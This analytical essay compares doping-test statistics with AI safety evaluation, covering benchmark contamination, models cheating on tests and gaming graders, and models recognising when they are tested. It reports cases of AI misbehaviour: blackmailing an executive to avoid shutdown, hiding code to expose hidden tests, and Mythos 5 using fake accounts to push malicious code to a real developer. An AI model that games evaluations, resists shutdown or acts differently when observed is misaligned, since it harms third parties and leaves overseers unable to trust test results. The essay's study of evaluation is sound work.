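|---|---|---|
| 95% | 34% | 99.8% |
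| 99% | 8% | 72% |
| 99.99% | 0.08% | 1.3% |

The 34%, 8% and 72% figures are Berry's. The last row uses the specificity that WADA later claimed for its growth hormone test. At that specificity, the problem nearly disappears for a single rider, so it matters a great deal whether WADA's claim is true.

A safe AI model is also more likely to fail at least one test when an auditor runs many. If it has a 1% chance of wrongly failing each of 40 independent hazard tests, it has a 33% chance of failing at least one.

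Berry also warned against the prosecutor's fallacy, treating a result that would be rare for an innocent person as proof of guilt. Suppose a suspect's blood matches a profile that one person in 1,000 has. In a city of a million people, about 1,000 would match. If the police picked him only because he lives there, the odds are roughly 1,000 to 1 that he is innocent. How much the match proves depends on how likely he was to be guilty before the test.

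The share of positive doping tests that are correct depends partly on how many athletes dope. Suppose 100 of 10,000 samples contain a drug and a test detects half of those. If its specificity is 99%, it correctly flags 50 samples and wrongly flags 99, so about two thirds of the positives are false. If its specificity is 99.99%, it wrongly flags only about one, and 98% of the positives are true.

So the specificity has to be known, and Berry didn't think the laboratory could know it. It had given the defence results from 139 samples it called negative and 27 it called positive. But it had sorted them using WADA's criteria, so the results couldn't show whether those criteria were right. To find out, he wrote, technicians would have to test samples from people known to have doped and people known not to have, without knowing which were which. *Nature*'s editors agreed in the same issue, accusing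 the anti-doping authorities of creating a culture of "suspicion, secrecy and fear" by not opening their methods to wider scrutiny.

### What the anti-doping scientists replied

The following month *Nature* printed three letters in response. One of them, *Doping* (Sottas, Saudan and colleagues, 2008), argued that a paradigm shift had taken place in testing. Sottas and his colleagues had worked on statistical methods that compare an athlete's testosterone ratio with the athlete's own earlier readings rather than a single limit for everyone. This protects people whose natural ratio is unusual, but a laboratory using individual limits still needs to know how often clean athletes exceed them.

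Larry Bowers, a senior scientist at USADA, the agency that had prosecuted Landis, gave the fullest reply. In *The International Antidoping System and Why It Works*, Bowers (2009) accepted Berry's statistical reasoning but said Berry had misunderstood steroid testing. He pointed out that laboratories run a confirmation test and look for several breakdown products, and that each further match makes an innocent explanation less likely.

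How much this helps depends on whether the tests err for the same reasons. Two independent tests that each have a specificity of 99% would both wrongly flag a clean sample only once in 10,000. Over eight samples, that reduces Berry's 8% chance of a false positive to 0.08%. But suppose a clean sample flagged by the first test has a 20% chance of being flagged by the second, perhaps because the athlete has an unusual metabolism. The combined error rate is then 0.2%, or 1.6% over eight samples. Analysing a B sample can reveal a mix-up or a contaminated bottle, but the urine comes from the same athlete, so it too offers little protection against a limit that is wrong for him.

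Bowers also listed published evidence for several thresholds. For one hormone, researchers had derived a limit of 5 units per litre from 1,400 urine samples, and another 120 samples were all below it. Laboratories initially used a limit of 10 to be safe. In another study, none of 1,200 women exceeded the limit for a marker of the steroid nandrolone, a result compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 0.25%.

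This answers the charge that the thresholds had no scientific basis, at least for those substances. It doesn't fully answer Berry's demand for blind trials under race conditions. WADA does send laboratories disguised samples, most of them from people who have taken a banned drug, but these mainly test whether a laboratory can find the drug. Bowers also cited the article describing the new growth hormone test, which CAS later relied on in Veerpalu's case. The article explained the method, but the limits that failed in that case came from separate studies that WADA had not published.

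Landis had posted 370 pages of the laboratory's records online, out of more than 4,000 pages of evidence, and invited the public to look for mistakes. One supporter claimed that bacteria had contaminated the urine. Bowers replied that the sample had arrived frozen within eight hours, that another marker of bacterial growth was absent, and that contamination wouldn't have affected the method used to convict Landis. He complained that outsiders had read individual pages without understanding the whole file. But he could rebut the claim so thoroughly only because the laboratory had kept detailed records and disclosed them. Until 2009, the rules had prevented anti-doping organisations from responding publicly to an athlete's defence.

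In 2010 Landis admitted to years of doping. His admission doesn't settle the argument about the test, because Berry had said he was not judging whether Landis was guilty. Berry later returned to the subject with Krista Fischer, an Estonian biostatistician who had given evidence for Veerpalu. According to Outside, they built their criticism of WADA around Veerpalu's case.

### Judgement calls and tiny traces

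Some doping tests don't produce a number to compare with a limit. In *Are doping tests in sports trustworthy?* (2022), the Norwegian scientists Nissen‐Meyer, Skotland and Boye argue that WADA's criteria for a positive result are often ambiguous. They quote staff at WADA's laboratories as saying "we know it when we see it" and that only an expert can clearly identify a positive.

Expert judgement can be accurate, but it is hard for an athlete to challenge. With a written limit, she can check whether a reading of 2.00 is above 1.87 and ask where the limit came from. If the analyst's criterion is unwritten, the most she can do is find another expert who disagrees. Scores for an AI model's answers are hard to challenge for the same reason when graders have no written rubric, and publishing the test questions would not solve this.

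Some laboratories can detect smaller amounts than others, so if a drug has no limit, the same urine sample might test positive in one laboratory and negative in another. Minimum reporting levels reduce these differences, so it is odd that the level WADA sets is the only threshold athletes can't contest.

More sensitive instruments also detect traces that may have come from food. Two American track and field athletes, Jarrion Lawson and Shelby Houlihan, tested positive for small amounts of steroids, trenbolone in his case and nandrolone in hers. Both told CAS they had eaten contaminated meat. CAS accepted Lawson's explanation in 2020 and cleared him, but it rejected Houlihan's in 2021 and banned her for four years.

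Neither athlete could win just by questioning the test's specificity in Berry's sense, because a laboratory can be right that a drug is present without knowing how it got there. The athlete then needs evidence about what she ate, often weeks after the meal. A published limit that allowed for contaminated food would spare some innocent athletes from having to find that evidence, but others could use it to work out how much of the drug they could take without failing the test.

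Athletes have even less scope to question why a drug is banned. Under the Code, WADA can ban a substance if it decides the substance meets two of three criteria: it may improve performance, it may harm health, or it violates the spirit of sport. Erik Boye, one of the Norwegian scientists, and Roger Pielke, an American political scientist, have criticised how WADA applies these criteria. Play the Game's *New study points to systemic shortfalls of scientific integrity in anti-doping* describes their objection that WADA doesn't disclose the evidence behind its choices. They say letrozole, for example, is banned although it has no performance benefit and carries little health risk. Athletes can't check whether a drug belongs on the list or appeal against its inclusion.

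### The cases that never reach a tribunal

Most of the evidence about how tribunals treat these tests comes from published decisions, which mainly cover athletes who contested their cases. In the study that WADA used against Lallukka, nine athletes had admitted taking growth hormone or accepted their sanctions, while only three had appealed. An athlete who accepts a ban may be guilty, or may have decided that lawyers and statisticians would cost more than she could earn in the rest of her career.

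The cases that reach CAS are likely to involve readings closer to the limit, newer tests or richer athletes than usual. Veerpalu's victory shows that a limit can be poorly supported, but the number of successful appeals can't be used to work out how many clean athletes have failed a test. For that, WADA would need to measure the false-positive rate on samples from people known to be clean.

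## What happens to results when developers know the test

To estimate how knowledge of a test affects results, AI researchers can copy a model, train one copy on material that resembles the test, and compare the two. Anti-doping scientists can't compare identical athletes in this way. AI researchers can also write questions that no model has seen and check whether scores fall.

Knowledge of a test can affect the result in three ways. The test items may get into a model's training data by accident. The developer may deliberately train the model for the test. The model may also find the answers, or a flaw in the grader, while taking the test, even if its developer has never seen the items.

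### Answers in the training data

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks, each based on a reported bug in open-source software that a programmer later fixed. The model gets the bug report and the old code and has to write its own fix. It passes if the new code passes automated tests that the model can't see.

OpenAI put SWE-bench Verified together in 2024, and it became a standard measure of progress in coding. In February 2026 the company stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives contamination as one reason. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about the tasks, over 15 turns each, to see what they remembered. All three recalled some of the tasks. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the description and the fix, including line numbers. Claude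 Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word.

These probes show that the models had seen some of the tasks, but not how much this raised their scores. The best clue is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description didn't mention. In its written reasoning, the model recalled the parameter from the software's release notes. If memory explained all 31 successes, it added 6.2 percentage points to the model's score, slightly more than the best score had risen in the previous six months (from 74.9% to 80.9%).

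The other reason was that many of the hidden tests were wrong. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. Some tests required a particular function name that the description never gave, so a correct fix with a different name failed. Others checked for features nobody had asked for.

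That is about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the set, so a model that had not been trained on the answers would be unlikely to score much above 84%. A model that had memorised them could score higher because it could reproduce the function names, so the two problems make each other worse.

### Published and new versions of safety tests

SWE-bench Verified measures a capability. The corresponding worry for a safety test is that a model has learned to refuse the published prompts but would still answer similar ones. The cleanest way to check is to write two equivalent sets of prompts, publish only one, and compare the model's responses to both.

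*AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, has 12,000 practice prompts, a tenth of them public, and 12,000 confidential official ones. A model that does much better on the practice set than on the official one has probably been fitted to the practice set. MLCommons also keeps spare prompts that it can rotate into the official set to check for the same problem. *AgentHarm* (2024), which tests whether AI agents will carry out harmful tasks, also has public and private sets and reports results on each separately.

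In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guardrails, which are models that screen users' requests and block harmful ones. He compared their performance on 1,300 prompts from published datasets with their performance on 145 new ones. The table shows how often five of the guardrails made the right decision.

| Guardrail | Published prompts | New prompts | Drop in points |
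|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 37.9 |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 9.9 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 |

The two sets of prompts behind these drops weren't equivalent. At least 500 of the published prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the new ones. A guardrail that approved every prompt would have scored at least 38% on the published set and 7% on the new one, a drop of more than 30 points without any contamination.

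The mix of prompts doesn't explain Qwen3Guard's result, because Young's totals imply that its score on harmful prompts alone fell from about 90% to roughly a third. But the new prompts were also harder. Published ones tend to ask outright for malware, while Young phrased his in business or research language. He acknowledges that he can't prove contamination, and that unfamiliar prompt styles could have caused the drop.

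Some of Young's labels are debatable too. One new prompt he gives as an example asks what security mechanisms protect against social engineering, which many people would consider safe to answer. He withheld his detailed templates to prevent misuse, so outsiders can't check how many of the 145 have debatable labels.

*SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) generated new safety prompts from records of real AI incidents and used them to rank 24 models. Kendall's τ between this ranking and one based on nine fixed tests was −0.016, where 1 means two rankings agree completely and 0 means they are unrelated.

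Most of the disagreement arose because the fixed tests measured two different things, though contamination could also have contributed. Seven of the nine tests measured whether a model refuses harmful requests, and the other two measured whether its answers contain harmful language. When Deniz and colleagues kept only the seven refusal tests, τ rose to 0.670, which means the two rankings put about 83% of pairs of models in the same order. The fixed tests had still lost much of their ability to tell good models from bad. In the Gemma 3 family, the smallest and largest models differed by 1.1 points on the fixed tests and by 8.3 points on the new prompts, where the largest model did worse.

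Rewording a published test doesn't always expose a weakness. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports a test of seven models on HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, in 60 languages. If the models had merely memorised which sentences to refuse, paraphrases should have got past them more often than the main version did. For six of the seven models, paraphrases succeeded less often overall, although a request-by-request comparison gave mixed results. On prompts from another collection, WildGuard, paraphrasing did help the attacker. Most of the prompts were translations, so the experiment is weak evidence about memorised English wording.

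### A published prompt that made models look worse

If developers train on published safety prompts, we would expect models to do unusually well on them. Libert and Henselmans (2026) found the opposite in *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Public View*. They work at the Aithos Foundation, which studies how reliably AI systems make decisions.

They started with a well-known scenario from November 2023 that tempts a model to trade shares on inside information. They wrote 200 versions with the same meaning, half of them close to the original in length, a quarter much shorter and a quarter much longer. They then ran each version 100 times on each model and counted how often the model made the illegal trade.

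Claude Sonnet 4 never broke the law. Qwen 3 broke it in about 31% of runs with the published wording, almost never with the much shorter versions, and rarely with the much longer ones. LLaMA 3.3 broke it in more than 85% of runs with the published wording and about 1% with the much shorter versions. An auditor who tested only one version would have concluded that LLaMA 3.3 nearly always fails or nearly always passes, depending on whether that version was the published wording or a much shorter one.

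Aithos' *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data* suggests that exposure to the prompt created a blind spot around it. That is possible, because text about this scenario on the web describes GPT-4 making the illegal trade, and a model trained on that text might continue the story the same way.

But some older models also did worst near the published wording, even though their training data should predate it. The scenario became well known because it made GPT-4 misbehave, so its wording may be good at causing misbehaviour. *Published safety prompts may create evaluation blind spots* (2026), a shorter version of the study, calls the cause an open question. It also notes that the original dataset carried a canary string to keep it out of training data. To settle the question, researchers would have to train two copies of a model, only one on the scenario, and compare them.

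### Training towards a test

Researchers at Anthropic have run such an experiment, though with deliberate training. In 2025 the company published *Agentic misalignment*, along with its methods. In one scenario, a model working as an email assistant learns that a company executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Models from several companies sometimes tried to blackmail him.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried several ways of stopping this, starting with the most obvious. They had Claude write tens of thousands of new scenarios with the same structure as the test, in which an AI could reach its goal by doing something unethical. They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on examples in which the AI refused to do so. The table gives the trained model's average rate of misbehaviour on three tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing somebody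 for a crime. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.

| Extra training | Tokens | Misbehaviour on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with the AI explaining its ethical reasons | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set with reasons | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

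The last two kinds of training, on scenarios like the test and on advice, did equally well on the tests. Only the training on advice also improved the results of a broader automated audit that covered other kinds of misbehaviour. It produced the best overall score for misaligned behaviour, even though its conversations look nothing like the test. In them, a person has the dilemma, and the AI only explains what it would recommend and why.

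Kutasov and colleagues call training on the test risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer. Something similar happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, two released models that the company had trained on test scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Opus 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 also differed in other ways, so comparing them isolates the effect of this training less well than the experiment does.

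Hiding the exact wording of the blackmail test would not have prevented this, because the training scenarios were new and shared only their structure with the test. A developer who knows what type of situation an auditor uses can generate thousands of similar ones.

The audit wasn't secret from the developer, Anthropic, which wrote it. It remained informative because the researchers didn't train on it. A company can keep its own test informative this way without hiding it. An outside auditor can't easily check whether a developer has trained on the test, so the auditor has more reason to keep the items hidden.

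These results come from one company's experiments on its own models, mostly the small and medium-sized ones. But a later study by Anthropic had similar results. After the company had reported substantial progress on the original blackmail test, researchers tested AI agents in new simulated workplaces and again found harmful behaviour, such as altering records and hiding a code change.

### Publishing only the best score

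A developer can also improve its result without knowing any of the questions. Chatbot Arena is a website where people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. Users write the questions, so developers can't memorise them in advance.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes how a few companies got round this. The site had an undisclosed policy that let them test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most in the period studied. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of votes. The researchers also entered models on the real site and found that submitting several versions could help even when the models were identical.

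A developer that reports only its best score from several attempts gains an advantage from luck in the measurement. If each score has a random error with standard deviation σ, the best of ten scores is on average about 1.54σ above the true value. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 10% of questions, and an auditor draws 100 new secret questions for each attempt. The standard deviation of the measured failure rate is then 3 percentage points, so the best of ten attempts will typically show a failure rate between 5% and 6%.

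The evidence from Chatbot Arena concerns user preferences rather than safety, but on any noisy test, a developer can get a higher score by making many attempts and reporting only the best. The auditor could prevent this by publishing every attempt, which wouldn't require revealing any questions.

### Finding the answer during the test

According to the description of a 2026 session at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, if a benchmark is never released, "contamination becomes impossible by design". That may be true of training data, but models can also look for the answers during the test.

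The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, reviewed its own records to see how often models had cheated. Hamin and Edelman, who introduced the results in late 2025, distinguish two kinds of cheating. In solution contamination, a model finds information that reveals the answer. In grader gaming, it exploits a flaw in the automatic scoring to pass without doing the task.

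CAISI had too many transcripts for people to read, so it gave them to three AI reviewers, along with a list of known tricks and a description of the intended solution. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) explains that each reviewer rated its confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI counted cases that averaged at least 5. People then checked every success CAISI reported. The reviewers may have missed some cases, so the rates below are minimums.

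| Benchmark | How models cheated | Share of runs solved by cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Looked up answers and walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up later versions of the software | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Switched off checks, or wrote code that suited only the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (attacks on known software flaws) | Crashed the server by some other means | 4.8% |

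In one CVE-Bench task, GPT-4o was supposed to exploit a specific flaw that would send a server into an endless loop. Instead, it overwhelmed the server with an unlimited stream of random data. The grader checked only whether the server had stopped responding, so the model passed. CAISI was using a version of the benchmark with some private tasks, but no one needs advance knowledge of a task to exploit a grader like this.

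Successful cheating was rare, but failed attempts were much more common. On Cybench, every model tried at least once to guess the answer without solving the puzzle, and none succeeded. Cheating can raise scores more when answers are easy to find. Another evaluator, Scale AI, found models looking up benchmark answers online. When it blocked the website that hosted many of the answers, scores fell by about 15%, according to NIST.

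The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used an AI monitor to look for attempted cheating in its hacking tests. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model AISI examined had tried to cheat. GPT-5.4's rate of attempted cheating was 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. More capable models didn't consistently cheat more or less than others. When AISI asked the models afterwards, they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. AISI reads transcripts by hand before it publishes a capability score, and says that to the best of its knowledge no cheating has got past this review.

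Cheating can also leave an evaluator without a usable result. METR (2026), an independent evaluation group, tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a skilled person would need for software tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more than any public model METR had tested in the same set-up. In one task, it revealed the hidden tests by concealing code in its intermediate submissions.

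METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 11 hours when it counted cheating attempts as failures, more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes, and 71 hours when it left them out (95% confidence interval: 13 to 11,400 hours). METR didn't consider any of these a reliable measurement, and relied partly on other evidence to conclude that the model fell short of OpenAI's critical threshold for self-improvement.

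All these results concern capabilities, where the error can make a model look more dangerous than it is. A model that looks up the answer to a hacking puzzle, for example, appears to be a better hacker than it is. In refusal tests the error usually runs the other way, since a model that has memorised which prompts to refuse looks safer than it is. Underestimating the danger is the worse mistake when deciding whether to release a model, although a model's willingness to break the rules of a test is itself a warning.

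### Faults that only an open test reveals

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified also supports publication. Three experts had independently reviewed every task before release but missed faults in dozens. Outside users also discovered that models could find later versions of the code in the project's own history. CVE-Bench has since closed several of its loopholes and publicly explained the changes.

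OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, partly because its probes had found much less contamination there. It audited that benchmark too after the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws OpenAI's recommendation. Automated reviewers flagged 200 of the 731 public tasks, and human engineers flagged 249.

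OpenAI had an interest in finding tests that wrongly failed its models. But the engineers also found tests that let incomplete fixes pass, and anyone who doubts the audit can look at the same public tasks. If the whole set had been secret, developers couldn't have shown that the tests were at fault.

Developers have also found real faults through open safety tests. The blackmail scenarios prompted Anthropic to look for the cause of the behaviour, which it concluded was largely Claude 4's safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools, so the model hadn't learned how to behave as an agent. Adding tool descriptions to ordinary safety exercises helped, even though the model never needed the tools. With only a score from a hidden test, the company would have known that something was wrong but not where to look.

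### Items, rubric and rule

The distortion of results is clearest when the test items are known, especially if the answers are known too. A model can then pass without the ability or disposition that the test is meant to measure. The direct evidence for accidental contamination comes from coding, where researchers can check whether a model recites a known answer. For safety, the best evidence is the Anthropic experiment, in which the problem extended beyond exact items to recognisable types of scenario. The comparisons between published and new safety prompts are harder to interpret because the new prompts usually also differ in difficulty or style.

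Knowing the rubric is dangerous when the rubric is bad. Knowing about "edit_only" helped only because the tests required something the task description didn't mention. If a grader accepts a crashed server as proof of a successful attack, models may discover that on their own, and secrecy mainly prevents others from pointing out the mistake. None of these studies published a sound rubric while keeping the test items secret, so any harm from doing that remains unmeasured.

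There is no comparable sign that knowing the rule does harm. In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's published statement of how Claude should behave, and on stories about AIs that behave well. The model's rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the constitution doesn't mention the test scenarios. A model that learns a rule this way may still break it in untested situations, but it has at least been trained on what the auditor cares about.

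## What happens when the model itself recognises a test

An auditor can keep its questions from a company's staff and out of the company's training data, but it still has to put them to the model, which may work out from the setting that it is being tested. In April 2026 the UK's AISI ran an open-source agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of the human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research, according to AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*.

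A model that recognises a test is more like the Volkswagen cars that ran cleanly whenever they detected laboratory conditions than like an athlete taking a drug test. The athlete always knows when she is giving a sample, but by then she can't change what is in her urine. A model produces its answers after the test has begun, so it could still adapt them to it, and an archived copy would produce new answers if an auditor retested it.

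Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably in a test, and it can mean recognising the test or recognising its purpose. A model may know that it is taking a hacking test without knowing that the auditor is also checking whether it obeys the rules. The auditor can keep this secret from the model, much as an athlete doesn't know which substances a drug-testing laboratory will look for.

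### How researchers measure awareness

The simplest way to measure test recognition is to count how often a model mentions that it might be in a test, either in its answer or in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. Anthropic found such remarks in roughly 9% of Claude Opus 4.7's transcripts from one alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as intended. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), who cite this figure in *The Evaluation Differential*, warn that counting remarks misses any recognition the model doesn't write down. Training can also stop a model from mentioning tests that it still recognises.

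Researchers can also ask the model directly. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated hacking challenges that AISI gave to eight models. While working, Claude Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation in only 2% of runs. When the researchers asked afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers described the exercise as at least partly an alignment evaluation. Some of the difference may be because the model recognised the evaluation without writing that down, but the question could also have suggested the idea.

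A third approach examines the model's internal activity. Using an interpretability method called Natural Language Autoencoders, Anthropic found signs of recognition in about 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, the public programming benchmark, and in 16% of a test of destructive coding, compared with under 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share. This comparison is essential because a detector that flagged everything would also show high awareness in tests. Outside auditors rarely have the access this method needs, and a model can internally represent a situation as a test without behaving differently.

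The newest results are much higher. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Anthropic's own audit, which used internal signals, gave 43% for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The 96% and the 43% aren't comparable, because AISI included cases in which the model merely considered the possibility, while Anthropic counted transcripts in which the internal signals were connected to a choice the model made.

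Anthropic says the model's awareness of being tested makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). In the LessWrong forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes what the model does. Without knowing the direction and size of the effect, readers can't tell how much to discount a good result.

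Written reasoning may also become less reliable evidence. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concludes that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

However, models can't recognise every test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a set-up in which none of the tested models could reliably tell the test transcripts from real deployment data. This result covers only the models of early 2026. Later, in April 2026, UK AISI still named evaluation awareness as a problem for its tests of whether models sabotage safety research.

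### An attack on a real developer

Models can also mistake reality for a test. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AISI tested how well seven models could break into two simulated networks across 122 runs, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). UK AISI's *Incident Report* says that AISI deliberately gives models open internet access and disables some safety filters during testing. In 10 of the runs, AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

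In the worst case, Mythos 5 failed to solve its challenge by permitted means and turned to a software repository that it assumed the target relied on. The repository belonged to a real developer who had nothing to do with the test. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code and used fake accounts to push for its approval. When another developer warned that the code was malicious, the model called it an "honest mistake" and tried to add it again. Nobody approved the change, and AISI found no real-world harm.

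Mythos 5 referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. AISI's first technical report, quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, said it was uncertain how far the model recognised that these people were real. Anthropic and AISI then each investigated the incident. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) notes that AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests.

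### What changed when the target was real

On a long task, software periodically replaces a model's record of its work with a summary, because the full record becomes too long for the model to process. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the developer was a real person outside the test and that the internet was real, then let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator with no internet access supplied the responses to the model's actions. In separate runs, they gave the model the same edited summaries and asked whether attacking would harm a real person and whether it was within the task.

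After about four additions on average, the model began to say more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but with all 16 additions it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it usually stopped, but it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs (12%, 95% confidence interval about 4% to 30%). That section was in a summary, whereas a model would normally find such a limit in its instructions, so the result may not apply to an order from the user.

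Other models were similarly inconsistent. Six of the seven that the researchers compared often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The result depends partly on how the question is worded. When the researchers asked only whether the developer was real, the mismatch was clear in only three models. Even so, an auditor who relied on the models' answers about a situation would have missed much of their behaviour in it.

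Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for treating the developer as simulated. It often inferred that the developer was an AI because the repository contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but human programmers who use such assistants keep the same kind of file. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found, in any model, supported the conclusion that the developer was simulated, which would have made it acceptable to continue. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning", although their evidence for its cause is indirect.

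When a model says it is in a test, it may therefore be making an excuse or a reasonable mistake rather than a correct inference. According to Anthropic, in four other incidents Claude's instructions said that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet.

### Better behaviour or better recognition

Järviniemi and colleagues then ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges to see whether they would attack an outsider. They distinguish two ways recognition could distort the results. A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may attack more freely than it would in reality and so appear more dangerous than it is, while one that suspects an alignment evaluation may hold back and appear safer.

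| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason in its written reasoning for not completing an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
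| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5's zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because GPT-5.5 mostly stopped when an attack looked difficult. GPT-6 Astra's 32% is hard to interpret because in 89% of its runs it correctly stated that the responses to its actions were fabricated.

AISI told all eight models that they were doing a hacking challenge but hid one of the scoring criteria, which was whether they left outsiders alone. Mythos 5 seldom mentioned that it might be scored on this, and the test revealed that it attacked outsiders. Later Claude models suspected an alignment evaluation much more often and attacked less. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed to the improvement, while AISI says it can't rule out that the models were cautious because they recognised that their alignment was being tested.

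A simple calculation gives an idea of how much awareness could explain. Suppose a model attacks in a share u of the runs in which it doesn't suspect an alignment evaluation, and never attacks when it does. If it suspects one in a share a of all runs, the measured attack rate is

r = (1 − a)u.

Suppose a model behaves unsafely in 60% of the tests it doesn't recognise and in none of the tests it does. If the share of tests it recognises rises from 2% to 96%, the measured rate of unsafe behaviour falls from 59% to 2.4%, although the model is just as dangerous when it doesn't suspect a test.

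But awareness alone could explain the fall to Mythos 5.1's 0.3% only if the model recognised about 99.5% of runs as tests, including some where it wrote nothing about it, and always held back when it recognised one. Better training therefore probably explains some of the fall. The reasons the newer models gave for stopping fit this explanation too, but a model trying to pass an alignment evaluation might write the same thing.

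AISI recommends treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model claims to be in a simulation. Mythos 5 attacked a real person while making this claim, and some models have also made it during ordinary use.

### The Evaluation Differential

Vishwarupe and colleagues call the gap between a model's behaviour in tests and in ordinary use the Evaluation Differential (ED). For one behaviour, such as deceiving the user, let P<sub>T</sub> be its average rate in test-like settings and P<sub>D</sub> its rate on the same tasks in settings that resemble deployment. Then

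ED = P<sub>T</sub> − P<sub>D</sub>.

Suppose a company promises that a model will scheme in no more than 10% of cases, and the model passes an audit with a measured rate of 5%. If being tested lowers the scheming rate by 20 percentage points, ED is −20 points and the rate in deployment is 5 − (−20) = 25%, well over the limit.

To compare different behaviours, Vishwarupe and colleagues divide the gap by the typical spread of the scores:

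nED = ED / (σ + ε), where σ = √((σ<sub>T</sub>² + σ<sub>D</sub>²)/2).

Here σ<sub>T</sub> and σ<sub>D</sub> are the standard deviations of the scores in the two settings, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by nearly zero. In the scheming example, if each case counts as either scheming or not, σ is about 0.34 and nED is about −0.58, which statisticians usually call a medium effect.

Averaging more test results can't reveal a gap between a model's behaviour in test-like and deployment-like settings. Suppose one model always misbehaves in deployment-like settings and never in test-like ones, while another misbehaves half the time in both. If an auditor tests each model equally in both settings and reports only the average, both models score 50%. To show the difference, the auditor has to report each setting separately.

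A large gap between how a model behaves when it recognises a test and when it doesn't undermines some conclusions more than others. If a model wrote a working computer virus during a test, it can write one, whether or not it recognised the test. An estimate of how often it would do so for ordinary users is less reliable, and a claim that it stays below a safety limit may be false.

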